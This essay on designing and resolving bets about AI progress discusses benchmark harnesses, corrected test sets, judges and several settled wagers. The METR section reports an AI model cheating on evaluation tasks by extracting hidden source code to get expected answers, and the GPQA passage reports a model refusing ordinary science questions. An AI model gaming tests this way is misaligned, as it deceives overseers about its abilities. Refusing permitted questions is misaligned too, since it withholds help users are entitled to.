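- the evidence arrives by the time the bet falls due;
- neither the bettors nor an AI company can easily change the result without real progress;
- the criterion still gives an answer if somebody corrects, replaces or abandons the source;
- the result depends on the thing that the two sides disagree about.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for scoring AI models. It produces a public number, which is useful for settling a bet, but that number alone may not determine the winner. For each row below, suppose Ana bets that an AI model will reach the threshold and Ben bets that none will. If only the listed model matters, the winner depends on a detail that many bettors would leave out of the terms.

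| Threshold | Model | Ben wins | Ana wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% with the same basic software for every company | 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features |
| A time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure | Over 270 hours if cheating counts as success |
| 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% on the original problems | 58.5% on the corrected problems |
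| 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions | Claude Fable 5 | 55.6% if refusals count as wrong answers | 93.2% if another model answers the refused questions |

The two Astra scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes both. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize publishes both scores, using the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with its maker's tools.

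A bet would need to specify the reasoning effort as well as the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low, so the result of a bet at a 50% threshold would depend on the setting. In the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Ana and Ben might not have thought of any of this in the spring of 2026. At the end of July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retained reasoning and condensed conversations on GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. Ana would probably have won a bet that relied on press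 reports. She would also win under terms such as "the highest score that ARC Prize itself publishes, with any harness and any setting", but both sides would have agreed to those terms in advance.

The GPQA scores depend on what counts as one model. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions for safety reasons. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI sent the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and reported the combined result. If Ana's claim is about a product that people can use, the combined score seems fair. If it is about what Fable 5 knows, neither score can settle it, because refusing a question doesn't show that the model doesn't know the answer.

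### When the model cheats

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

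METR's standard method counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but this leaves several of the longest tasks with no data, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

Ben would win a bet that specified the standard method and a threshold of 24 hours. But the confidence interval for that method runs from 5 to 40 hours, so he could easily have lost if METR had used other tasks. Ren and Khoja set a lower threshold, giving a 90% chance that AI agents will manage tasks of eight hours or more by March 2027. All three estimates are above that threshold, although the bottom of the standard method's interval is below it. Ren and Khoja name METR "and/or other publicly available evaluations" as their source, but don't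 specify what happens if two evaluators disagree.

METR also tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. Ana and Ben should still say what happens if a developer blocks the publication they are waiting for.

### When the questions are wrong

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains FrontierMath, posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that corrected scores would follow. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the 350 problems and dropped another 12, together 42% of the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A bet due on 31 May would have had an official score that Epoch AI had already said it would correct, with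 the new version still 12 days away.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original Tier 4, solving 18 of the 48 private problems. On the corrected version it scored 58.5%, or 24 of 41, according to Doroshenko's newsletter, which tracks benchmark results. Shrinking the set alone could have raised the score to at most 18 of 41, or 44%, so at least six more correct answers must have come from the corrections or from running the model again.

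GPT-5.2's scores show a similar jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported 17% for one version of the model on the old Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists 32% on the new Tier 4, though the two runs may have used different settings.

Smaller changes could also decide a close bet. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch let models use ten times as much text per problem in November 2025, then regraded one Tier 4 problem and rewrote another in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, or 9 of 48, but Epoch had marked three problems wrong because of connection errors. Getting one of those right would have raised its score to 20.8%, enough to win a bet that it would reach 20%.

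Ben might also worry that OpenAI had an advantage, since it funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. This is the opposite of what Ben would fear, though the difference isn't statistically significant. If he had insisted on only the held-back problems, he would have lost at a 50% threshold even before the corrections.

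SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, has worse problems. In each task, a model changes the code and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

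Two months before OpenAI published the audit, Ren and Khoja gave an 85% chance that an AI would score over 90% on this benchmark by the end of August 2026. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 418/500, or 83.6%. To exceed 90%, it would also have to pass at least 33 of the flawed tasks, perhaps by luck or by remembering the original fix from its training data. Remembering is plausible because every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

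Excluding the flawed tasks could also reverse the result. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks. If none of the solved tasks were flawed, the model had solved 97% of the remaining 418. The true share is probably lower, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. Still, Ana could lose a bet that a model would reach 90% on the published benchmark but win the same bet on a cleaned-up version.

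Naming a successor benchmark in advance would not have solved this. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, so the errors could help either side of the bet.

Ana and Ben can use the version of the benchmark that exists when they bet, or whichever version is current when the bet falls due. Freezing the version keeps the difficulty fixed, but it also keeps the errors, and the publisher may stop running new models on the old version. Using the current version seems better if both sides care about the truth, but Ben should expect it to favour Ana a little, because many of the errors found so far made models look worse than they were. He can ask for better odds to make up for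 this.

These measures also tend to become less reliable as models get stronger. METR's longest estimates for Sol are outside the range in which it trusts its own tasks, and OpenAI notes that better models make flaws in a test easier to find. If Ben wins under the terms whenever no valid score exists, Ana could lose because AI improved too quickly for the test to measure. Grilo's offer on superintelligence had a similar bias, since he would win if Metaculus failed to resolve the question in time.

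Even an undisputed score may not settle the underlying disagreement. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the real world often doesn't. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that general intelligence means coping flexibly with new situations and that success on well-known tests can't establish it. Someone who believes this could still bet on a benchmark, but losing would give them little reason to change their mind.

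### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus helped write that essay, and his bet with Brundage uses tasks instead of benchmarks. They took ten of the tasks from Marcus's earlier proposals and left out physical work such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The last two columns separate what judges could check from what they would have to decide for themselves.

| Task for the AI | What judges can check | What they must decide |
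|---|---|---|
| Follow a film it has not seen | Answers about plot and characters | Whether it knows when to laugh |
| Understand a new novel | Answers about plot and motives | Whether it reads beyond the literal text |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they are as good as those in the *New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Progress and puzzles solved | Which games make a fair sample |
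| Write legal briefs | Invented cases | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Test results | How much testing is enough |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | The amount of human help | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The amount of human help | Dramatic quality |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Whether the result is correct | How important it is |
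| Turn published proofs into a form that software can verify | Whether the software accepts them | Whether the formal version means the same as the original |

Success on the book, screenplay and discovery tasks is almost entirely a matter of opinion. The other seven tasks are not enough to win the bet, so Brundage needs the judges to accept at least one of these three. Actual prizes won't help the judges much, because Nobel committees often wait decades to honour a discovery, and the judges have to decide for themselves whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. One reader thought that success on these tasks would show something close to superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

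The judges can consult anyone and spend months on their decision. They must decide whether each task is *feasible* by the end of 2027 for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. This protects Brundage from losing merely because no company had a reason to build a system for a particular task, such as writing obituaries. But it also means the judges must predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that. The judges must also decide how general the successful systems are, because ten entirely separate systems, one for each task, wouldn't count.

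Only the proof task needed a long amendment, although it looks the easiest to measure. It originally covered "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about this setup and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had first framed the task. A published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, which in turn rely on others, so a system might have to translate many earlier papers into formal mathematics before it could start on the assigned one. Under the amended terms, a proof qualifies only if everything it cites is already in a library of formal mathematics, or if the system can fill any gaps by reading at most *N* additional pages. The AI must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

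Getting all 20 papers right is a demanding standard, because a system that handles 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance (0.95^20) of doing so. It would need a success rate of 96.6% to have an even chance. Requiring 18 out of 20 would have made the result depend less on a single awkward paper. The result also depends on who picks the papers, and the terms leave that to the judges.

In June 2026 the published terms still gave *N* as "TBA" and did not name any judges, so nobody had the authority to say which of the tasks AI could already do. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus forecast in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Outside forecasters were optimistic about some of the measurable tasks over a longer period. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030,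 and a 90% chance for the proofs.

The two men will probably find it harder to agree on judges as the deadline approaches, because each will be better able to guess how a candidate would rule. They should have chosen the panel when they signed. Ren and Khoja name the judge in advance in some of their forecasts. They give an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI will write a number theory paper worthy of *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with Litt as the judge and a $100,000 limit on the cost of running the AI. That is clearer than an unnamed panel, although they don't say who takes over if Litt is unavailable.

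### A bettor who judges his own bet

Caplan is both a party to his bet with Karnofsky and its judge. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky therefore breaks even on average if his chance of winning is 1,000/6,000, or 17%.

Caplan must judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of a future in which AI systems build enormous quantities of things in space for their own purposes. If no human makes, sells or buys any of it, statisticians might leave it out of world output, and Karnofsky would lose a bet on official figures despite the enormous output. The wording addresses Trammell's worry that GDP could fail to reflect a technological transformation.

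It also gives Caplan enormous discretion, but two features of the bet limit the danger. One is that Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it *plausible* that output crossed either line, which is an easier standard to meet than showing that it did. The other is the distance between the thresholds and normal growth. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will be about 1.8 times its 2024 size in 2044, while reaching four times that size takes 7.2% a year. Caplan is unlikely to face a close call unless something very unusual has already happened. (A reader joked about output reaching 3.99 times.)

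These terms pass the clairvoyance test because the claim is about what Caplan will find plausible, which someone who knew the future would know. But anyone else has to guess how he would value a factory on the Moon. If Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated, the money is no longer at stake, but one of three substitutes he chose will still name a winner.

People who judge themselves are not always lenient. Benaich's *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions every year, and Lee notes that of the previous ten, it counted only two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also required every condition of a prediction to hold. But Benaich had only his reputation at stake, and half of his grades were "partly correct", a grade that can't settle a bet with one winner. Caplan's arrangement suits two people who trust each other, but it would be a poor model for strangers and does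 little to persuade an outsider that the right person won.

### Letting a platform or an AI decide

Strangers can use a forecasting platform instead. Metaculus staff decide how its questions resolve, while Manifold normally leaves that to the person who wrote the question. Polymarket, where people bet real money, sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who may have bet on the result themselves.

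Old questions can go out of date before they resolve. A Metaculus question from 2020 asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and requires one system to do four things:

- pass the kind of Turing test that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a difficult test of common-sense reading;
- reach the top quarter of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
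- explore every room in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, so whoever resolves the question will have to decide what would have won it. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten past exams in the system's training data, and nobody outside the company can check that for a model trained on much of the internet. Fergusq's warning about Grilo's bet applies here, since a dispute over a defunct chatbot contest could delay the settlement of a $10,000 bet on superintelligence.

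Ana and Ben should also copy the exact wording into their own terms. Ren and Khoja took many of their forecasts from Manifold, but changed the year in some and added clarifications to others. If Ana and Ben bet on a changed version and wrote "as Manifold resolves it", the original question could settle the bet on a different date or by a different standard. Manifold questions also change as their creators answer comments, and the site adds AI-written summaries of those answers to the terms.

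Some people already ask AI models to judge forecasts. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable whether several predictions had come true, including one that AI could make a simple video game from a single paragraph of instructions. Both models judged that this one probably had, citing games whose sellers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had done more of the work than the sellers implied. The models' agreement adds little, because both relied on the same weak evidence.

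OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro compared AI and human judgements on a larger scale. After an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents examined each one several times, and a researcher used their summaries to label 200 as broken. Five software engineers also reviewed every task, and this process found 249 broken. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common answer. OpenAI considers the AI-assisted process the more cautious of the two. The result is encouraging for using AI to gather and sort evidence, but a person made the final decision, and whether a code test is fair is a narrower question than whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

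If Ana and Ben want an AI to settle their bet, they should agree in advance on the question and documents to give it, and allow an appeal to a named person. They should also avoid a model from a company whose success is the subject of the bet. Naming the exact model is less useful for a long bet, because its developer may withdraw it before the bet is settled.

### Rewriting "AI will do research by 2029"

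Suppose Ana says "AI will do research by 2029" and Ben disagrees. To say who is right, even a clairvoyant would have to ask whether "by 2029" includes the year 2029, which field the research must be in, whether the AI has to work alone or only help a scientist, and whether one lucky result would count.

They find that Ben expects AI to remain an assistant that needs a researcher to direct each project, while Ana expects it to complete projects by itself. They decide to base the bet on machine-learning research, where an AI can run the experiments without a physical laboratory. They choose NeurIPS, a large annual conference in the field, because its reviewers will assess the papers anyway and won't know about the bet.

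| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | One AI system writes two batches of ten papers, and NeurIPS accepts at least three from each batch for its main track. |
| The AI's part | The AI chooses the methods, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes the paper. People may supply a research question of up to 200 words, computers and the submission form. |
| System and cost | The same named version of the model writes both batches. It can use any harness, but each paper may cost at most $100,000 in computing. |
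| Registration | The team announces each batch publicly before submitting it. Papers outside the two batches don't count. |
| Source | The conference's online proceedings show which papers it accepted. The team publishes complete logs of the AI's work and a signed statement of what people did. |
| Date | NeurIPS accepts the papers by 31 December 2029, and the logs are public by 31 January 2030. |
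| Version | The final papers count as they stand in the proceedings on 31 March 2030. Withdrawn papers don't count, and later changes don't reopen the bet. |
| Fallback | If NeurIPS closes or bars AI-written papers, the arbiter sends the registered papers to three of its former reviewers. A paper passes if two of them would have accepted it. |
| Arbiter | A person whom both sides name now, with two named substitutes, decides any dispute within 60 days. Nobody who works for the AI's developer can serve. |

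Ben asked for the second batch to protect himself against a lucky result. Suppose a weak system has a 10% chance of getting any one paper accepted. It then has a 7% chance of getting at least three out of ten accepted. If 20 teams each try one batch with such a system, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds. If each team needs two successful batches, the chance falls to about 9%.

Ana asked for the fallback because, under the first draft, the bet would be called off if NeurIPS barred AI-written papers. She pointed out that the organisers might bar them because too many good ones were arriving, which would cancel the bet just when she was right. She also wanted any harness to count, since her claim is about what AI can do, not how it does with basic software.

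A team could still hide the help that people gave, though the logs make this harder. Ana would also lose if an AI could do the work but nobody registered a batch. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by asking what is feasible, but Ana and Ben prefer a result they can look up, so she asks for longer odds to cover the risk. She might have given the original sentence an 80% chance and give this version only 35%, which is a good reason to set the odds only after the wording is final.

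## What happened when AI bets came due

Ana and Ben's bet on NeurIPS papers would not be settled until 2030, but a few real bets about AI already have a result, or one side has little chance left of winning. Most were for cash or pride, but a donation bet would raise the same questions about who may declare a winner, and when.

### Seven milestones by 2026

In April 2022, a post on the discussion site LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was much too high and replied with their offer to bet on seven milestones. Besides the 2030 version, they offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the seven would be reached by 1 January 2026.

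Two readers accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 deadline, so he needed a 75% chance that at least two milestones would occur to break even on average. A third reader was willing to bet on 2030 if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would void the bet. Within a year, someone asked whether OpenAI had triggered that clause by testing GPT-4 for months before releasing it, and the reader who had proposed the clause wasn't sure.

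The middle column gives Barnett's own later criticism of each milestone.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Position at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Average scores were well above 80%, but an average doesn't cover every subject |
| A training run of over 10^30 calculations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have got there | Uncertain, because companies rarely publish the cost of a run |
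| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed no real insight | Met, on published scores |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS, counting only the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | Probably met, but developers had moved on to newer tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | He had overestimated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
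| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at close to human speed | He still thought he was right | Not met |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | Not met |

Barnett first became less confident of winning because of results on the MATH benchmark. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a difficult set of competition problems. In June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored over 50%. He then downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from GPT-2, a small and outdated model, because nobody had trained a larger one for the test. He cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, adding that he had learned more about the dataset than about AI.

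The structure of the bet was also worse for him than it looked. If seven independent milestones each have a 25% chance, the chance that at most one occurs is 0.75^7 + 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6, or 44%. He and Besiroglu would have been more likely to lose an even bet than win it, even if they were right that each milestone was unlikely. Their odds improve because the milestones depend on some of the same advances. If either all seven occurred or none did, their chance of winning would be 75%.

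Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although no milestone had clearly been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in every subject. A reader thought that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet another milestone, and Barnett explained that the terms counted the cost of one training run, not of the machine. He said he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023.

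Both men paid. One of the winners promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research, and asked for the right to reverse the settlement if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", meaning that AI progress slowed. This was generous, but a bet isn't settled if either side can reopen an early concession.

The concession also avoided an argument over the terms, which excluded any benchmark result where some of the test questions had been in the model's training data. A determined loser could have used that clause against almost any model trained on the internet, and one commenter later cited evidence that models had seen parts of MATH. The 2025 olympiad problems were new, so that milestone was harder to dispute, but the winners needed two milestones. In a comment under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett named another technicality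 that might have let him win: researchers might stop publishing scores on the benchmarks he had chosen. In early 2025, traders in that market gave him and Besiroglu an 8% chance of winning.

The bet was a poor test of the claim that had provoked it. Critics pointed out that someone could agree with the post that dangerous AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2029 and still refuse an even bet, because that estimate did not imply a 50% chance of two milestones. Barnett never thought that high scores would soon transform the economy. After the concession, he said that in two years his median date for AI doing very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for a radical change in the human condition from about 2070 to 2047, which was still far beyond the seven years in the original post.

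### Caplan's economics exams

Barnett had meanwhile taken AI's side in a bet about college exams. In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on his latest labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Barnett, who was then studying AI trends at Epoch AI, bet him $500 at even odds that an AI could earn As.

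By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A- on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an earlier one. The bet is off if Tabarrok excludes more than four exams. Caplan is again judging his own bet, but unlike his later bet with Karnofsky, this one allows appeals.

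GPT-4 took the same midterm that March. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. That would have been the fourth-best mark in the class, and 60 was enough for an A. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that the training data included his blog post with the suggested answers, but friends who knew the field told him it didn't. He then gave GPT-4 a newer exam, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported another A. The new exam is better evidence, because no model could have memorised its answers.

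In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also marked the original paper, trying to copy Caplan's nitpicking. He reached the same grade but wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. One A doesn't guarantee As on five out of six exams. A system with a 73% chance of an A on each exam would have only a 49% chance of winning the bet for Barnett, and one with a 90% chance would have an 89% chance.

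Caplan wrote that he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, so he wasn't conceding. That corresponds to an AI with roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam. By early 2025, Manifold traders gave him a 7% chance of winning. Neither Caplan nor his opponent appears to have announced a settlement, and the terms don't require Caplan to hold the exams before 2029.

Caplan also has no financial reason to hurry. Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023, and Caplan noted that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. Barnett, who expects fast progress, paid up front and must wait for his winnings, whereas a pessimist about survival in a pay-first bet receives the money up front. The two agreed that the terms already allowed for expected inflation. But under their wording Caplan "owes Matthew $500" if the AI passes, and they didn't specify whether he also returns the prepayment. Read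 literally, the terms would give Barnett back only his own money. They surely meant him to win something, and a clause giving the total payment would have removed the doubt.

The exams were a fairly good test of Caplan's scepticism as he first expressed it, because he had used a bad mark as evidence that AI was overrated. After GPT-4 got an A, he called the software an exception to his base rate. Some of his readers had never accepted the exam as a test. One said that exam results had little to do with the skills AI needs at work, and another would have preferred a bet on something with economic value, such as writing film scripts. Caplan still holds the sceptical side of his growth bet with Barnett, which does not depend on exam marks.

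### A three-year bet "won" in three months

Alexander's bet on AI images shows what can go wrong when the side that expects to win announces the result. In 2022, image models could draw most of the things in a request but often mixed them up. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, a model might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought slightly better models would fix this within months. Vitor, one of his readers, thought the models had no real understanding of how things relate, and that fixing this would take something close to general intelligence.

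Alexander proposed terms that June. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth;
- oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat that wears a top hat;
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail;
- 3D render: an astronaut in space who is holding a fox with lipstick on;
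- pixel art: a farmer inside a cathedral, with a red basketball in his hands.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each had at least one image that was right "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

The requirement that an image match "every particular" of its prompt is strict, but needing only one success in ten images makes the test lenient. Suppose a model gets any given image right one time in fifteen. Its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (14/15)^10, or about 50%, so its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts is also about 50%. Alexander could have won with a model that failed more than nine times out of ten, which was not what Vitor meant by solving the problem.

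Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer, reasoning that the original bet had not required a robot.

Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of them to judge the images. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because the object that might have been a bell looked like a globe and seemed to be attached to the llama's rear. None of them saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company counted one clear success and said the bet should continue. (It gave the stake as $3,000, but the agreed stake was $100.)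 Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

Forecasters expected an image model to win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality by the end of 2023. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) records a 90% community forecast that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, by then. Traders in a prediction market put the chance at 62%. But when Surge AI tested the newest models in January 2024, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 passed two of the five prompts and Midjourney passed none. Some traders were furious. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen remained confident that a model would pass by 2025, but asked how well five prompts could measure understanding of images.

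Alexander had another possible win near the end of 2024, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* argued that Google's new model had done enough to win the bet, though it allowed that a strict judge might not find the basketball red enough. Alexander later gave similar Imagen 3 pictures three out of five, the number he needed. This time he tried to reach Chen, got no answer and let the bet continue.

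On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, which got all five right at the first attempt. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published that July, Alexander reported that Gwern agreed he had won. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander accepted that the judges were right to reject the earlier models, which seemed to have got some details right by accident. A few such accidents could have won him the bet under the one-in-ten rule.

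Vitor also conceded but, according to *Open Thread 390*, complained that Alexander had slightly altered the terms to suit the models, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander agreed that this was bad behaviour towards a real opponent and apologised. His settlement post had said that the two of them agreed to use robots, which is hard to reconcile with the apology.

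His 2022 claim would have been premature even with perfect pictures, because the terms set the test for June 2025. Image models were unlikely to get worse by then, but the fixed date still mattered because it prevented him from trying one model after another and stopping at the first lucky batch. He had already tested several models in 2022, and one of them produced an acceptable picture on the eleventh attempt at one prompt.

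The argument about understanding went on. *Open Thread 390* mentions Marcus's objection that the result was a "straw man" and that developers might have trained on the prompts, which had been public for three years. Alexander answered that 4o did about as well on new prompts of similar difficulty. He had also shown that it still failed on a more complicated prompt, in which a fox wearing lipstick reads a newspaper with a ball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder. He thought the model was running out of something like working memory. A critic could say that the model failed because it didn't understand the scene, and five short prompts aren't enough to decide between the two explanations.

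### Yudkowsky, Christiano and the olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it much harder to agree on a bet. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly smooth, and Yudkowsky expected it to become more erratic as AI approached superhuman ability. In late 2021 they spent many hours looking for a near-term event for which these views implied different probabilities.

Christiano, irritated by the charge that reality keeps surprising people like him, was willing to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky thought it was easier to predict where AI would end up than how it would get there. He suggested that Christiano list specific predictions of what smooth progress would look like, for Yudkowsky to bet against as a whole. Yudkowsky's critics say this left all the forecasting to Christiano, and that a theory with no distinctive short-term predictions is weak. His defenders reply that someone who thinks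 the future is hard to predict can fairly bet against a long list of confident predictions.

The defenders are right that such a bet is possible. If Christiano gave each of 20 predictions a 90% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 75%, they could bet on every one at odds that break even at about 82%. But Yudkowsky would have to state his probability, because without it nobody could tell how many failures would count in his favour.

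The only bet that attracted wide attention was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the world's best school mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Christiano's final numbers from November 2021. He put a 4% chance on an AI built before one of the 2022–2025 contests being able to solve that contest's hardest problem, and an 8% chance on one being able to win gold. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold, though he had spent less time on his estimate.

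Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if he won, because Yudkowsky's probability of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log2(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. The difference is fair, because both men thought a gold unlikely and neither would have learned much if no AI had won one.

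On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the contest's own graders had given its system a gold-level score. Each system solved five of the six problems.

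Whether that met the terms depends on which wording applies:

| Wording | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest is able to get a gold (Christiano's 8%) | Met, if the companies did not alter their systems after seeing the problems |
| The AI solves the hardest problem, as Christiano defined it (his 4%) | Not met, because neither system solved problem 6 |
| The IMO Grand Challenge as first set, with open-source software and proofs that a computer can check | Not met, because the systems were private and wrote ordinary prose |

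For the bet in the middle row, Christiano's rule normally picked problem 6, but switched to problem 3 if that was about combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra. Those were the topics in 2024, so the rule picked problem 3. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, failed on problem 3 that year but solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had managed. A rule that always picked problem 6 would have led to an argument about 2024, especially since AlphaProof took far longer than the contest allows.

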